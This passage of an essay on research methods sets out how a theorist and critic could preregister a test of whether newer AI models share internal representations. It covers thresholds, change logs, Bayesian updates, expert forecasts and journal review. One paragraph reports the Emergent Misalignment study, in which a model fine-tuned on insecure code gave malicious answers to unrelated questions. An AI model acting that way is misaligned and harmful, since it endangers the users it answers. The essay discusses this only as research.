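| Resolution rule | Success if the newcomer's score is at least 80% of the older image model's, and failure otherwise | Tyner and colleagues' replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition of success |
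| Judge | Dr Rao, who has no stake in either claim, with Dr Lind as substitute | Bakker's two coders agreed on the number of hypotheses in only 14% of plans |
| Dates | Registered on 1 December 2026; closes on 31 December 2028; the judge reports within 60 days of an eligible release | Registered Reports, which journals promise to publish, have 44% positive results, against 96% in ordinary articles |
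| Log of changes | A public list that nobody can edit, giving the date of each change, the reason, and what its author had already seen | Claesen and colleagues found undisclosed changes in 24 of 27 studies |
| Meaning of each result | Both sides sign a statement of what success and failure would leave undecided | Baumeister and Vohs approved a test of ego depletion, then said they hadn't considered it definitive |

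Suppose the older image model and the text model share 16% of their neighbours and τ is 2%. The corrected score is 0.14 / 0.98, or about 0.143, and the resolution rule requires the newer model to reach 80% of that, or about 0.114. If τ is the same for the newer model, it must share at least 13.2% of its neighbours with the text model. The older model's score goes into the document before registration, so everyone knows the target.

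The wait will be much longer than the ten days in Thomas and colleagues' study. They could use any general-purpose chat model from four large companies, but this test needs an unusual kind of model with weights that anyone can inspect. If no eligible model appears by the end of 2028, the judge records the prediction as untested, and neither side may cite it as support.

Before registration, the judge should run the program on three sets of invented results: an obvious success, an obvious failure, and a mixed case in which the newcomer passes on one set of photographs but falls short on average. The mixed case would expose a program that accepts a single pass, as the one in *Layered Mutability* did. She should also write her own version of the program, because repeating a test with the same code repeats any errors in the code. Xu and Chen's AI system seemed to improve, and the improvement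 held up on new questions, but an audit then found that their code had been sending the model the correct answers.

Deviations recorded in the log need to have consequences. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen failed to record one set of hashes before their first confirmatory run, so they logged the deviation and downgraded all the study's results from tests to descriptions. The theorist and her critic could adopt a similar rule: any change made after someone has measured the newcomer would make the result exploratory.

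### What the result would be worth

The theorist's 54% follows from her chain. If all four links hold, she thinks the newcomer has a 90% chance of passing. If any link fails, she expects what the critic expects, which is 30%. So her forecast is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54

A success would multiply the odds of her claim by 0.54 / 0.30, or 1.8, and a failure by 0.46 / 0.70, or about 0.66. A reader who began with even odds would move to 64% after a success or 40% after a failure.

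That is little to learn from a wait of up to two years, but the theorist can make the test more informative before she registers it. She could train small networks on artificial data containing a known natural latent and check whether inputs that share it end up as neighbours. If the result raised her confidence in the last link from 70% to 95%, a successful prediction would multiply her odds by 2.1 and a failed one would multiply them by 0.53. If inputs that share the latent did not end up as neighbours, she would learn that neighbour overlap is the wrong measure without waiting for anyone to release a model.

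Even a clear success would leave several questions open, and the signed statement should list them. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may agree because they all learned from what people find worth recording. Testing that explanation would require data that people didn't select, such as recordings from randomly placed sensors. The test also compares AI models only with each other, not with human minds. Concepts that matter for alignment, such as honesty or consent, don't show up in photographs as plainly as dogs do.

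The number of photographs could also mislead readers. With a thousand photographs, the test can measure the agreement between two particular models quite precisely, but it includes only one new model, so it provides little evidence about how the next one would score. A failure would also be ambiguous, because it might come from any of the four links.

### Parts of preregistration with no use here

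A fixed statistical plan guards against p-hacking, which can't happen in a purely theoretical argument. The proof that Bob's latent contains Alice's is such an argument, so for this part of the claim the theorist needs only to state her definitions and assumptions.

Most of the standard form's questions about participants are also irrelevant, because the theorist has nobody to recruit, assign to groups or keep unaware of the hypothesis. She can use as many photographs as she likes, so a rule for when to stop collecting them protects against very little. The rule for choosing the new model serves the same purpose as a psychologist's stopping rule, because a theorist who could keep testing new models until one passed would eventually succeed.

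Psychologists may keep a registered plan private until they publish, which protects their ideas from competitors. A theorist who did this would miss out on criticism of her chain of reasoning while she could still repair it, which is the main short-term benefit of registering.

### Asking experts what they expect

The theorist and the critic both have a stake in the outcome, so their forecasts may not reflect what other researchers think. In *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed routinely collecting predictions of research results before the results are known. Readers can then check whether a result is surprising instead of relying on hindsight. A null result also becomes more interesting if most experts had expected an effect.

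Alignment researchers have tried something similar. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, so it is hard to claim that the field had expected them all along.

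But ratings of surprise can't be turned into likelihood ratios. For the image model, the judge could ask 30 researchers which of the two claims they find more plausible and what probability they give to the newcomer reaching the 80% mark. If supporters of both claims gave similar probabilities, the test wouldn't distinguish between the claims, whatever the theorist and the critic had written. It's best to ask before registration, while the theorist and the critic can still choose a better test.

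### Review before the test

Critics who read the derivation before the test might ask why a text model should make the same predictions as an image model, or whether the 80% threshold follows from the theory. It doesn't, because the theorem gives no number for how much agreement to expect. The theorist could then derive one, or admit that the threshold is a judgement and lower her confidence in the derivation.

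This kind of criticism currently depends heavily on luck. *An alignment journal: features and policies* describes feedback on online forums as very uneven, with deep expert review for only the most popular work. The Alignment Journal, which is meant to fill this gap, has begun inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It will focus at first on conceptual and theoretical research, pay its reviewers, and publish a guide by the reviewers with each accepted paper.

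The journal hasn't announced anything like a Registered Report. When a reader asked whether it might accept papers based on their experimental design, Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, said the editorial board would decide but that he considered it a low priority. He expected publication bias to affect foundational work less than experimental psychology, and compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics.

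This answer works better for proofs than for forecasts, because a theorist can publish a derivation and keep quiet when its prediction fails. Still, the journal could provide half of what a Registered Report does, review before the test, without changing its rules. A theorist could submit her derivation as an ordinary theoretical paper before any test, and the reviewers could use their published guide to name the link they trust least. The other half is publication of the outcome, for which she would need the judge's promise to report it or an editor willing to reserve space for it.
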